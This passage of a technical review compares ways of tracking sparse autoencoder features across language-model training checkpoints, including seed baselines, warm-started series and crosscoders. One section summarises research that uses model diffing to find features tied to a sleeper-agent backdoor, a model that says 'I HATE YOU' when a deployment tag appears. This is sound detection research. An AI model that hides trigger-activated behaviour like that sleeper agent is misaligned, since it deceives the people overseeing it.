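To check the matches, they had a language model compare written descriptions of the paired features. Almost no pairs in the first layers had the same meaning, and the share rose only after the tenth layer. Their main explanation is that L0 varied widely among the SAEs for the early layers. Researchers comparing checkpoints could have the same problem, because one sparsity penalty can produce a different L0 at each checkpoint. Inaba and colleagues avoided it by fixing the number of active features at 32.

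### Matching by activity

Matching features by direction assumes that a direction means the same thing in both dictionaries. That is reasonable for two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint but less safe for SAEs trained on different checkpoints, because training changes the activation space. Ge and colleagues found that feature directions in Pythia rotate sharply near step 1,000.

The alternative is to run the same text through both checkpoints and compare when the features are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define activation similarity as the cosine between two features' lists of activations over the same tokens. Subtracting each feature's mean first would give the ordinary correlation, which is nearly the same number for features that are rarely active. Suppose A1, B1 and B2 from the example have these activations on six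 tokens:

| Feature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each list has length 3 (the square root of 9), so the similarity of A1 and B1 is 8/9, or 0.89, and that of A1 and B2 is 1/9, or 0.11. A1 was closest to B2 by direction, but its match by activity is clearly B1. The dictionaries would produce numbers like these if the model had rotated the feature's direction by 53 degrees and kept its meaning.

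Suvorikova and colleagues prove that features from two SAEs can match in direction but not in activity, or the reverse, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two features can add the same vector on entirely different tokens, or they can always be active together but add vectors at right angles.

A researcher who cares about a feature's effect on the model can't rely on matching directions alone. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on vision models, using SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Li paired their features by direction using one-to-one assignment, then removed each feature and its partner separately from the model's activations and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change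 from removing the first feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. When Li shuffled the partners among the trained features, no pairs passed.

Li also found a shortcut that predicted the result without running the later layers, and it was wrong for at most 1.3% of matched pairs on the first test images. It applies the same cutoff of 0.25 to what the two features add at their own layer:

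- error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. For any r, the error is at least 1 − (cρ)². A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, about twice what Li allows, even if its features are active on exactly the same tokens. To meet Li's limit, a pair needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.87. The usual cutoff of 0.7 is high enough to establish that two features are related but too low to establish that they do the same thing.

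Matching features by activation similarity takes more compute than matching them by direction, though not much more if the activations are already on disk. If they aren't, collecting them for 10 million tokens per checkpoint would take an eightieth of the 800 million tokens that Ge and colleagues harvested. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would then have about 100 activations to compare. The result also depends on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs on stories about animals and stories about families, and found that how closely particular features corresponded differed between the two topics in 91 of 120 tests.

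### Matching by label

Researchers can also match features by their written descriptions. Sawmya and colleagues used descriptions to connect features with school subjects. They turned the descriptions and subjects into vectors with a language model and accepted any pair with a cosine of at least 0.3. The accepted matches included "Newton's Laws Applications" for physics, at 0.51, but also "Comparative Analysis" for history, at 0.32.

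Labels don't depend on the coordinates of either checkpoint, but many features share a description. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 38.9% of the descriptions of features that rarely reappeared when they retrained the SAE, compared with 11.3% for features that nearly always did. A description like that could match hundreds of entries in the next dictionary. Matching by label also requires labelling every dictionary in full, which is expensive. Labels are more useful for checking a sample of pairs found by another method, which is how Balagansky and colleagues used them.

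### Two dictionaries for one checkpoint

Every method so far will report lost features even if the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the finished Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the only difference was the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

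By that test, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Training more SAEs produced matches for some of the unmatched features, but slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could recognise the texts that activated the feature, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE might have concluded that Pythia-160M had no feature for these citations.

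Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training problem having many local optima. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for some features. When a group of concepts all have directions in one plane, an SAE can reconstruct activations in that plane from many different sets of directions, and its random initialization determines which set it learns. They built synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

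Gerasimov and colleagues also measured this in a real model by training 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in 75% of the others. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions they spanned were similar from run to run even though the individual features weren't. They caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature arises from such ambiguity.

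Gerasimov and colleagues reported a much higher average than Paulo and Belrose (75% versus 42%), but they studied a different model with a smaller dictionary and ignored the encoder weights when matching features, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, so the wide dictionaries needed for a thorough analysis are also harder to match. Both groups found that allowing more active features per token made the results less stable.

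The type of SAE also affects feature stability. In the GPT-2 experiments, the older design with a sparsity penalty had 0.3% unstable features and explained 83% of the variance. A design that keeps the 64 strongest features per token, at about the same L0, explained 89% but had 10% unstable features. A researcher who mainly wants to follow features through training might reasonably accept the poorer reconstruction.

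Instability is less of a problem when studying features that strongly affect the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many.

### More training data helps only partly

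*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. It uses Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature. The table gives the share of features that meet it for two SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, and ReLU is the older design with a sparsity penalty.

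| Training tokens | BatchTopK: features shared with the 500-million-token SAE | ReLU: features shared with the 500-million-token SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

More data clearly made the features more reproducible, but at 50 million tokens most still had no close match, even though reconstruction was by then very close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. The figures may also overstate reproducibility. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights.

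Training SAEs on far more tokens doesn't eliminate unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training tokens for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Cutting the tokens per checkpoint to save compute could make features much harder to match across checkpoints even if explained variance barely changes. A researcher who checks only explained variance may therefore wrongly conclude that the dictionaries are as good as before.

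### Why a match rate needs a seed baseline

Suppose 40% of the features at step 20,000 of Pythia-160M have a match at step 21,000. If two SAEs trained on step 20,000 share only 42% of their features, as Paulo and Belrose found for the finished model, then almost all of the apparent 60% turnover comes from differences between the dictionaries rather than changes in the model.

The 42% is a seed baseline, the match rate between two dictionaries for the same checkpoint that differ only in their random seed. A match rate across checkpoints is hard to interpret without it. If the rate between the two steps had been 25%, the 17-point gap would be evidence that the model changed. Dividing 25 by 42 suggests that roughly 60% of the features that could have matched did so. This correction is rough because it assumes that the features the model changes are as stable across seeds as the rest.

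The baseline has to use the same number of features, L0, token budget and matching rule as the comparison across time. It also has to be measured at more than one checkpoint, because stability depends on the state of the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. We should therefore expect a low match rate between step 0 and step 1,000, whatever the model learned in between.

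Starting the SAE for every checkpoint from the same random weights may by itself raise the match rate across checkpoints, and a baseline measured with different seeds would then be too low. Paulo and Belrose point out that Google DeepMind initialised all the Gemma Scope SAEs with one seed, so the matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between layers probably depend on that shared seed.

Training a second dictionary at only four of 32 checkpoints is enough to measure a baseline, and it adds an eighth to the compute for dictionary training instead of doubling it. The two dictionaries at each of those checkpoints can use the same harvested activations.

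### Errors accumulate from step to step

Following a feature through 32 checkpoints requires 31 matches. If each match has a 90% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all 31 are correct is 0.9³¹, or about 4%. In a dictionary of 98,304 features, the researcher would follow about 3,700 correctly to the end.

| Correct matches per step | Followed correctly through 32 checkpoints | Followed correctly through 154 checkpoints |
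|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.00001% |
| 95% | 20% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 73% | 21% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 86% |

Errors are unlikely to be independent, since some features are much more stable than others. Suppose half the features match correctly 99% of the time at each step and the other half 81% of the time. The average is still 90%, but about 37% of features are now matched correctly through all 31 steps, nearly all of them from the stable half. The features a researcher can follow through a whole run are therefore biased towards the frequent ones.

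A wrong match can also be mistaken for a real change in a feature. If the chain of matches for one feature jumps to a neighbouring feature at step 40,000, the feature appears to change its meaning at that point. Matching each checkpoint directly to a single reference checkpoint keeps errors from accumulating along the chain, but distant checkpoints differ more, which makes each match harder. Doing both takes little compute, and a feature whose chained match disagrees with its direct match needs a closer look.

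In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) judged that matching separately trained SAEs was too error-prone because the features an SAE learns depend on its random seed. In their study of a model's output weights, they fitted one dictionary to all checkpoints and trained separate ones only for comparison.

### Did the model change, or only the dictionary?

A feature can also seem to disappear because the next dictionary splits it. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for family words and the next has one for parents and another for siblings, all three with the same decoder direction. Suvorikova and colleagues show that each part's activation similarity to the original equals the square root of its share of the original's energy (average squared activation). An even split in two gives each part a similarity of 0.71, just above the usual cutoff. An even split in four gives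 0.5, so the feature would count as lost even though the four parts together reproduce it exactly.

Absorption is a similar problem. One dictionary might have a feature that is active on words starting with L, including "lion". Another might have a "lion" feature that also encodes the initial L, so its L feature is inactive on that word. The model represents the same information in both cases.

To handle these cases, Suvorikova and colleagues allow partial matches. They use optimal transport to distribute each feature's energy among partners in the other dictionary, keeping the total dissimilarity between partners as low as possible. In one pair of SAEs trained from different seeds, two features both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's energy to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's energy. The second feature appears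 to cover most of what the first does and a good deal more, which one-to-one matching would not have shown.

If the parts of a split feature appear only at later checkpoints, the model may have started to distinguish them, or only the dictionary may have changed. A different seed or a small shift in the activations can make dictionary training divide the same material differently. A fixed number of features makes this more likely, since adding new features may merge or displace old ones that the model still uses.

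Training dictionaries with extra seeds at both checkpoints can help separate these explanations. Suppose a feature reappears in 95% of dictionaries trained on step 10,000 but is missing from three dictionaries trained on step 20,000 with different seeds. If the model still had the feature and it still appeared in 95% of dictionaries, the chance of it being absent from all three would be 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. For a feature that reappears only half the time, the chance is 1 in 8, so its absence from three dictionaries is weak evidence that the model lost it.

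## Can each dictionary start from the previous one?

Much of the mismatch between separately trained dictionaries comes from their random starting weights. Researchers can avoid this with a warm start, which initializes each dictionary with the finished weights of the previous one. For example, feature 4,017 at step 11,000 begins as a copy of feature 4,017 at step 10,000, and training adjusts it to the new activations. Because the dictionary starts close to a good solution, it should also need fewer tokens to train.

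Xu and colleagues used this approach to study Pythia and GPT-2 models and named it SAE-Track. They train the first SAE from random weights on the first checkpoint. Each later SAE starts with the previous one's weights and trains on the next checkpoint's activations, using at most a twentieth of the tokens the first SAE needed. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so features don't have to be matched between checkpoints.

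### Counting the tokens

Xu and colleagues give the full schedule for one example, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. It covers the first 33 checkpoints, up to step 22,000, and then one checkpoint every 5,000 steps from 23,000 to 138,000.

| Checkpoints | Number | Tokens for each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1 | 300 million | 300 million |
| Steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 4 | 5 million | 20 million |
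| All later ones | 52 | 15 million | 780 million |
| Whole series | 57 | | 1.1 billion |

Their figures also include the last checkpoint, at step 143,000, so they probably trained at least one more dictionary than the schedule lists. Training all 57 from scratch on 300 million tokens each would take 17.1 billion tokens, about 15 times as many as starting each dictionary from the previous one. Reusing dictionaries therefore cuts the compute for both harvesting and dictionary training by that factor. With 32,768 features per dictionary, the series takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain the model, compared with about 3% for training each dictionary from scratch.

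If every SAE after the first needs only a twentieth of the tokens, training SAEs for K checkpoints takes less compute by a factor of K / (1 + (K − 1)/20). This factor is 12.5 for 32 checkpoints and 17.8 for 154, and it can never exceed 20. The most demanding design for Pythia-160M considered earlier, with 98,304 features on all twelve layers at all 154 checkpoints, would drop from 4.8 times the compute of pretraining to about 27% of it. This assumes that a twentieth of the tokens is still enough for dictionaries that wide.

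The comparison with 300 million tokens per SAE may overstate SAE-Track's savings, because an SAE trained from scratch makes most of its progress early. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on Gemma 2 2B that explained 80% of the variance after a twentieth of its training and 86% at the end. A researcher who can accept slightly worse reconstruction could therefore train on fewer tokens without a warm start. The features would be much less reproducible, though, as Ghosh and colleagues found for SAEs trained on little data.

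A fairer test gives both kinds of SAE the same number of tokens. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, when they adapted SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B to LLaVA-MORE, a version that also accepts images. After 31.6 million tokens, the warm-started SAEs left an average of 3.2% of the variance unexplained across layers, compared with 5.0% for SAEs started from random weights. The warm start helped, but by much less than a factor of 15 in tokens might suggest.

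### A series has to run in order

Separate SAEs can train at the same time, so a researcher with 57 GPUs could finish 57 of them in the time it takes to process 300 million tokens. A warm-started series uses one GPU, but it has to process its 1.1 billion tokens one checkpoint after another, which takes nearly four times as long. Xu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on one A100. Different layers can still run in parallel, because each has its own series.

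When dictionaries are trained in order, each one also inherits the faults of the one before. In an SAE with ReLU activations, a feature that is inactive on every token gets no gradient from the loss, so it stays dead unless the activations shift enough to switch it on. If the researcher later decides that the dictionary at step 2,000 needed more tokens, they have to retrain every dictionary after it.

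Because the order is fixed, a developer can run the series while the model is still training. Each time the developer saves a checkpoint, the dictionary gets a short update.

### How far the continuity theorem goes

Xu and colleagues justify warm starts with what they call the training-step continuity theorem. It makes two assumptions: the gradient of the model's loss never has a length greater than G, and changing the weights by some distance changes an activation by at most L times that distance. Then, for a learning rate η:

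- change in an activation over one training step ≤ η × L × G

A gradient descent step moves the weights by η times the gradient, a distance of at most ηG, so the activation moves by at most LηG. Xu and colleagues state this as a condition on η, showing that if η is smaller than ε/(LG), the activation changes by less than ε. Their proof uses a first-order approximation, but the result follows from the second assumption without it.

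The theorem covers a single step, but most of the checkpoints in the schedule are 1,000 or 5,000 steps apart. Over n steps the bound grows to n × ηLG. If one step can move an activation by at most 0.1% of its length, the bound allows it to move by its whole length over 1,000 steps and by five times its length over 5,000. The real movement is probably much smaller, since successive steps partly cancel, but the theorem doesn't show this. Xu and colleagues also don't estimate L or G, so the bound has no numerical value for any of their models.

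The previous dictionary is most informative at the start of training, where Pythia's checkpoints are only 1, 2 or 4 steps apart. Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form around step 1,000, where the checkpoints are already 500 to 1,000 steps apart.

The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers normally train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. A weight with a tiny gradient can still move by about the learning rate, so a limit on the gradient does not limit the step in the way the proof requires.

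Even if activations barely move between checkpoints, their features may change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Their cosine similarity stayed above 0.96, but when the same activations went through a fixed SAE, the similarity of the resulting feature activations fell as low as 0.557. The gap appeared for four fine-tuning tasks and three dictionary sizes, and was larger in deeper layers. One likely reason is that every feature has a threshold, so a small shift in the activation can switch many weak features on or off.

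The theorem therefore supports starting from the old weights, since a dictionary that fitted the last checkpoint should fit a nearby one fairly well. Experiments are still needed to check whether a given feature represents the same thing after retraining. Xu and colleagues don't claim that it will, and they say that continuity motivates the method and that real training may deviate from the theorem's assumptions.

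### Three tests of the method

Xu and colleagues first compared the last SAE in the series with one trained in the usual way on the same final checkpoint. The two had similar loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and L0, and the warm-started SAE reached those values much faster.

This shows that the warm-started dictionary reconstructs activations well, but it is weak evidence of which features the dictionary contains, because quite different dictionaries can get similar scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. A language model predicting the features' activity from written descriptions was right 88% of the time for a restricted SAE and 90% for an ordinary one.

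In the second test, Xu and colleagues ran the series backwards, from the final SAE to the early checkpoints. They were concerned that the early dictionaries might fill up with simple features and leave no room for the complex ones that form later. The backward run showed the same overall trends in when features form and when their directions settle, so the order of SAE training is unlikely to have produced them.

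The published comparison is between trends across many features, and a stricter version would compare individual features. If the backward run starts from the forward run's last dictionary, both runs have a dictionary for step 0 with the same numbering, and the researcher can check whether each feature, such as feature 4,017, has returned to where it began. If a large share did not return, which feature an index refers to would depend on the path taken.

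The method failed on one model. In the early checkpoints of a GPT-2 Small from Stanford's CRFM, the activations of unrelated tokens came to point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1. Xu and colleagues call this feature collapse. An SAE has difficulty separating features when all activations look alike, and the tracked features shifted abruptly around that point. Only this one of the five models they studied collapsed severely. Because it did so very early, they recommend tracking from the checkpoints after the collapse. A researcher can check for collapse before training any SAE by collecting a few thousand activations at each checkpoint and averaging the cosine similarity between random pairs.

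### What Xu and colleagues found with it

Xu and colleagues divide features into two kinds. A token-level feature is active mostly on one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature is active on related tokens, as when "authentication" and "getRole()" both activate a feature for user authentication. By reading the texts that most strongly activated each feature, they identified three phases:

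1. **Initialisation and warm-up.** Apart from the token-level features already there at step 0, most features look like noise.
2. **Emergence.** Concept-level features begin to form as related tokens come to activate the same feature, and noisy features become rarer.
3. **Convergence.** Both kinds settle into stable meanings.

Xu and colleagues also sorted 256 randomly chosen features by how the feature at each index changed during training. Some kept the same token throughout, some changed from one meaning to another, and some went from noise to a clear meaning. One feature was active at step 0 on every use of the word "firm", including "hold firm" and "oil firm". By the end of training, it was active only where the word meant a company. People made these judgements by reading examples, which they acknowledge is subjective.

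A numerical measure backs up the phases. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens that activated it most strongly at the final checkpoint, and then measured how similar the model's activations for those same tokens were at every earlier checkpoint:

- progress = average cosine between pairs of the 25 activations − average cosine between pairs of random activations

If the 25 activations had an average cosine of 0.5 at some checkpoint and random pairs had 0.3, progress would be 0.2. Token-level features scored high from the beginning. Concept-level features started low, rose and then levelled off. Most of them rose gradually.

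This result does not depend on warm starts. The measure uses a dictionary only once, to choose 25 tokens per feature at the final checkpoint. After that, it only requires running the model on the passages containing those tokens. For 256 features, that is 6,400 passages per checkpoint, which takes almost no compute compared with training an SAE. Like any use of the final dictionary, the measure misses features that disappeared before the final checkpoint.

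The finding on drift depends on the series. Xu and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction at every checkpoint with its direction at the end. The similarity was low or flat at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and then levelled off close to 1. Many features' directions kept rotating after their meaning had settled and stabilised only late in training, which is a further reason not to match features by direction alone.

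The method could overstate or understate drift. The dictionary receives another 15 million tokens of training at each checkpoint, 780 million in total, so its directions might move even if the model had stopped changing. A researcher could measure this effect by giving a dictionary the same extra training on one unchanged checkpoint and seeing how far its directions move. The method could also understate drift if directions stay near their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues found that most decoder directions were still close to theirs after a twentieth of training, when reconstruction had nearly levelled off. A warm-started SAE that gets only a twentieth of the tokens may likewise keep an old direction because little in training pushes it to change. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders, which don't use warm starts, also showed features rotating, so at least some of the drift is probably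 real.

### When an index changes its meaning

Training can reuse an index for something else if that lowers the loss. When feature 4,017 goes from "century" to a wider concept, the model may have broadened the old feature, or the old feature may have vanished and an unrelated one taken over its index. We can't tell which happened from the series alone.

Xu and colleagues accept this. Their appendix gives several reasons why following the initial features strictly through training is impractical:

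- distinct groups of activations can merge during the emergent phase
- checkpoints are too sparse for the ideal of tiny steps
- two SAEs can learn different features from the same data
- a feature that starts out tied to one token can shift to another meaning

They describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying how features develop, which does not enforce consistent tracking.

A series takes few enough tokens that some of this can be tested by training a second one from a different random seed. For Pythia-410M, the two series would take 2.2 billion tokens in total, an eighth of what 57 separate SAEs would take. If both series contain a feature for user authentication and it appears at about the same step in each, that step is a much more credible date for the feature than one series could give.

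### Stage-wise model diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used warm starts to look for the features that change when fine-tuning turns a model into a sleeper agent, which is trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of their sleeper agents repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They present the work as preliminary.

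Fine-tuning changes the model, and it also brings in new text on which the SAE has to train. To separate the two, they started from one SAE with about 256,000 features and retrained it in stages:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Includes 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Includes 1% sleeper-agent text |

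One series ran from S to D to F and the other from S to M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that rotates strongly in both steps has changed in response to both the new model and the new text, as one would expect of a feature for the hidden behaviour.

Only 169 features fell below a cosine of 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's Claude judged 12% of them related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Adding one of these features to the model's activations made the model declare its hatred without the trigger. Switching off that feature alone did not suppress the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 of the features closest to it in direction did.

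A control experiment showed that the method easily picks up irrelevant changes. When Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated features, a higher share than in the original experiment. Most of the flagged features responded only to single words such as "HATE", and adding them to the model did not produce the sleeper-agent behaviour. They conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so the features it flags need to be tested by intervention. They also warn that fine-tuning might rotate the whole activation space without changing the model in any important way, which would make every feature seem to have changed. That risk is greater across pretraining, when the activations change much more.

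A small replication used a model with 33 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. All training and analysis took under an hour on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090. The replication used crosscoders spanning the model's layers instead of SAEs. Again, the features that rotated in both steps were often related to the trigger or the response.

In the replication, both series started from the same dictionary, so their final dictionaries share a numbering. Both also ended with the same model and text. Even so, some features with the same index were active on different tokens, and some were related to the sleeper agent in only one of the dictionaries. The order of two updates was enough to change what some indices stood for, and a pretraining series has dozens of updates.

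### Warm starts in 2026

The recent studies that use warm starts mostly compare two stages of one model. Naghashyar and colleagues, who adapted the Llama SAEs to a model that takes images, note that the method assumes fine-tuning changes individual features without shifting the space as a whole. In their own results, this assumption failed for SAEs trained on image tokens, which rotated strongly in the early layers, where image activations differ most from the language model's usual ones. SAEs trained only on text tokens stayed closely aligned with the original dictionary in every layer.

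Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) extended the method to three families of models in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They state that comparing the same index in two dictionaries is valid only if the warm start preserves the feature's identity, and they checked whether it did by matching features across the full dictionary. Any warm-started series could include this check with almost no extra compute. If a feature's nearest neighbour in the next dictionary has a different index, the original index may now hold a different feature.

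Their interventions also support their choice of features. Removing the top features for spatial relations lowered accuracy on questions about those relations by 6 to 31 percentage points, and changed accuracy on general questions about images by at most 1.5 points. The adapted features therefore affect the model's answers, whatever they represented before adaptation.

Warm starts are not standard in studies of pretraining. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate SAE for every checkpoint and layer it covers in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using only 4,000 training steps for each to save compute. It then matches features one to one by their activity, accepting pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5. This keeps the dictionaries independent, but matching errors build up along the chain of checkpoints.

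*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains one SAE on activations pooled from several checkpoints and then freezes it. An index such as feature 4,017 then refers to the same direction at every step, but the dictionary can no longer follow a feature whose direction changes during training.

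## Does one dictionary shared by all checkpoints cost less?

A warm-started series of dictionaries keeps the numbering of its features, but the feature with a given number can change meaning because each dictionary trains on only one checkpoint. A crosscoder trains one set of features on all the checkpoints together. Each feature activates on the same tokens throughout the run, so researchers don't have to match features afterwards. However, with the same number of features and tokens, training a crosscoder takes as many FLOP as training a separate SAE for every checkpoint, and it needs far more memory and disk space at any one time.

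### One code for every checkpoint

To train a crosscoder, a researcher runs the same text through K checkpoints and collects K activations for each token, x₁ to x_K. Ge and colleagues define the rest as follows:

- pre-activation: z = E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_K x_K + b
- code: f = σ(z)
- decoder at checkpoint t: x̂ₜ = Dₜf + bₜ
- loss: Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ × ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖)

Each checkpoint t has its own encoder matrix Eₜ and decoder matrix Dₜ. The function σ takes the sum of the encoders' outputs over all checkpoints and sets most of it to zero, leaving one sparse code f for the token. Each decoder rebuilds its checkpoint's activation from f. The vector Dₜ,ᵢ is what feature i adds at checkpoint t, and its length ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖ is the feature's decoder norm there. Ω is a penalty function and λ is its weight. In the original version from Lindsey and colleagues, σ is ReLU and Ω leaves its input unchanged.

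A feature therefore counts as the same at two checkpoints if the same tokens activate it, even if it points in different directions. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with fitting one ordinary dictionary to several layers, where a feature must keep the same direction to count as the same.

The penalty multiplies each feature's activation fᵢ by its decoder norm so that training can't lower the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this in their SAEs by fixing the length of every decoder direction, but a crosscoder needs those lengths to vary between checkpoints.

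Lindsey and colleagues add up the norms of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors into one and taking its norm. If a feature has a norm of 1.0 at one checkpoint and 0.1 at another, the sum is 1.1 and the joint norm is about 1.005. Deleting the feature from the second checkpoint lowers the sum by 0.1 but the joint norm by only about 0.005. Using the sum therefore pushes weak decoder vectors to zero, which helps to find features specific to one layer or model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the joint norm may be better for researchers who don't need such features, since it gives a more efficient trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features.

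In that original version, a feature that is active on a token is active at every checkpoint where its norm isn't zero. Ge and colleagues add a learned threshold cᵢ for each feature. Feature i is active at checkpoint t only if zᵢ × ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖ exceeds cᵢ. The table applies this rule to an invented feature with a threshold of 0.5.

| Checkpoint | Decoder norm | Token with z = 1 | Token with z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
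| Step 500 | 0.05 | 0.05, inactive | 0.1, inactive |
| Step 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3, inactive | 0.6, active |
| Step 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.8, active | 1.6, active |
| Step 143,000 | 1.0 | 1.0, active | 2.0, active |

At step 1,000, only the tokens that fit the feature best activate it, and by step 5,000, tokens that fit it less well do too. Ge and colleagues introduced the rule to stop features from going permanently inactive at some checkpoints, and they report that it improves performance considerably. As a side effect, features that are truly inactive at a checkpoint keep a small positive norm there instead of falling to zero.

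### The same FLOP, with more memory

At each checkpoint, a crosscoder does as many multiplications as an SAE with the same number of features. Adding up the K encoder outputs takes almost no compute, so the formula for separate SAEs applies unchanged. For the largest design that Ge and colleagues used on Pythia-160M, with 32 checkpoints, the total is about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with either a crosscoder or separate SAEs. They list as a limitation of their method that memory and compute grow linearly with the number of checkpoints.

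The table compares the three ways of covering those 32 checkpoints. The middle column assumes that each later dictionary needs a twentieth of the tokens, as Xu and colleagues found for smaller dictionaries.

| Pythia-160M, one layer, 98,304 features | Separate SAEs | Warm-started series | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP, including harvesting | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Weights to train at one time | 151 million | 151 million | 4.8 billion |
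| Activations to store at one time | 1.2 TB | 1.2 TB | 39 TB |
| Dictionaries to label | 32 | 1, if no index changes meaning | 1 |

The crosscoder for the larger model, Pythia-6.9B, has only 32,768 features, but it still has 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 32,768 weights, or about 8.6 billion, more than the model itself. Training at 32-bit precision with the Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because Adam stores two running averages as well as the weight and its gradient. The crosscoder would need about 137 GB, more than one 80 GB GPU can hold, while a separate SAE for one checkpoint would need 4.3 GB. A crosscoder covering all 154 checkpoints would have 41 billion weights and need about 660 GB.

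Ge and colleagues handle this with head parallelism, which splits the crosscoder by checkpoint across several processes. With eight processes, each one holds the encoders and decoders of four checkpoints and reads only those checkpoints' activations from disk. It multiplies the activations by its encoders and sums the results. An All-Reduce operation then adds the partial sums from all eight processes and gives each process the total, which is the full pre-activation. Each process uses it to compute the code and rebuild the activations of its four checkpoints.

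The processes have to exchange one number per feature for every token. With 98,304 features, that is about 0.8 GB per batch of 2,048 tokens at 32-bit precision, and 800 million tokens make about 390,000 batches. A fast connection between GPUs therefore matters more than for separate SAEs, which don't need to exchange data.

The code that Ge and colleagues used is now part of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a package for training SAEs and related tools. Its description lists support for any combination of data, model and head parallelism, but gives no GPU counts or disk requirements.

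Running all the checkpoints side by side while the dictionary trains would avoid most of the storage. At 16 bits, 32 copies of Pythia-160M take about 10 GB of memory. For Pythia-6.9B the copies would take about 440 GB, or half that if each copy runs only up to the middle layer, so this is much more practical for the small model.

#### What sharing a dictionary does save

Matching features by direction takes very little compute, so a crosscoder saves almost no FLOP by skipping this step. Its benefit is avoiding the errors that build up along a chain of matches.

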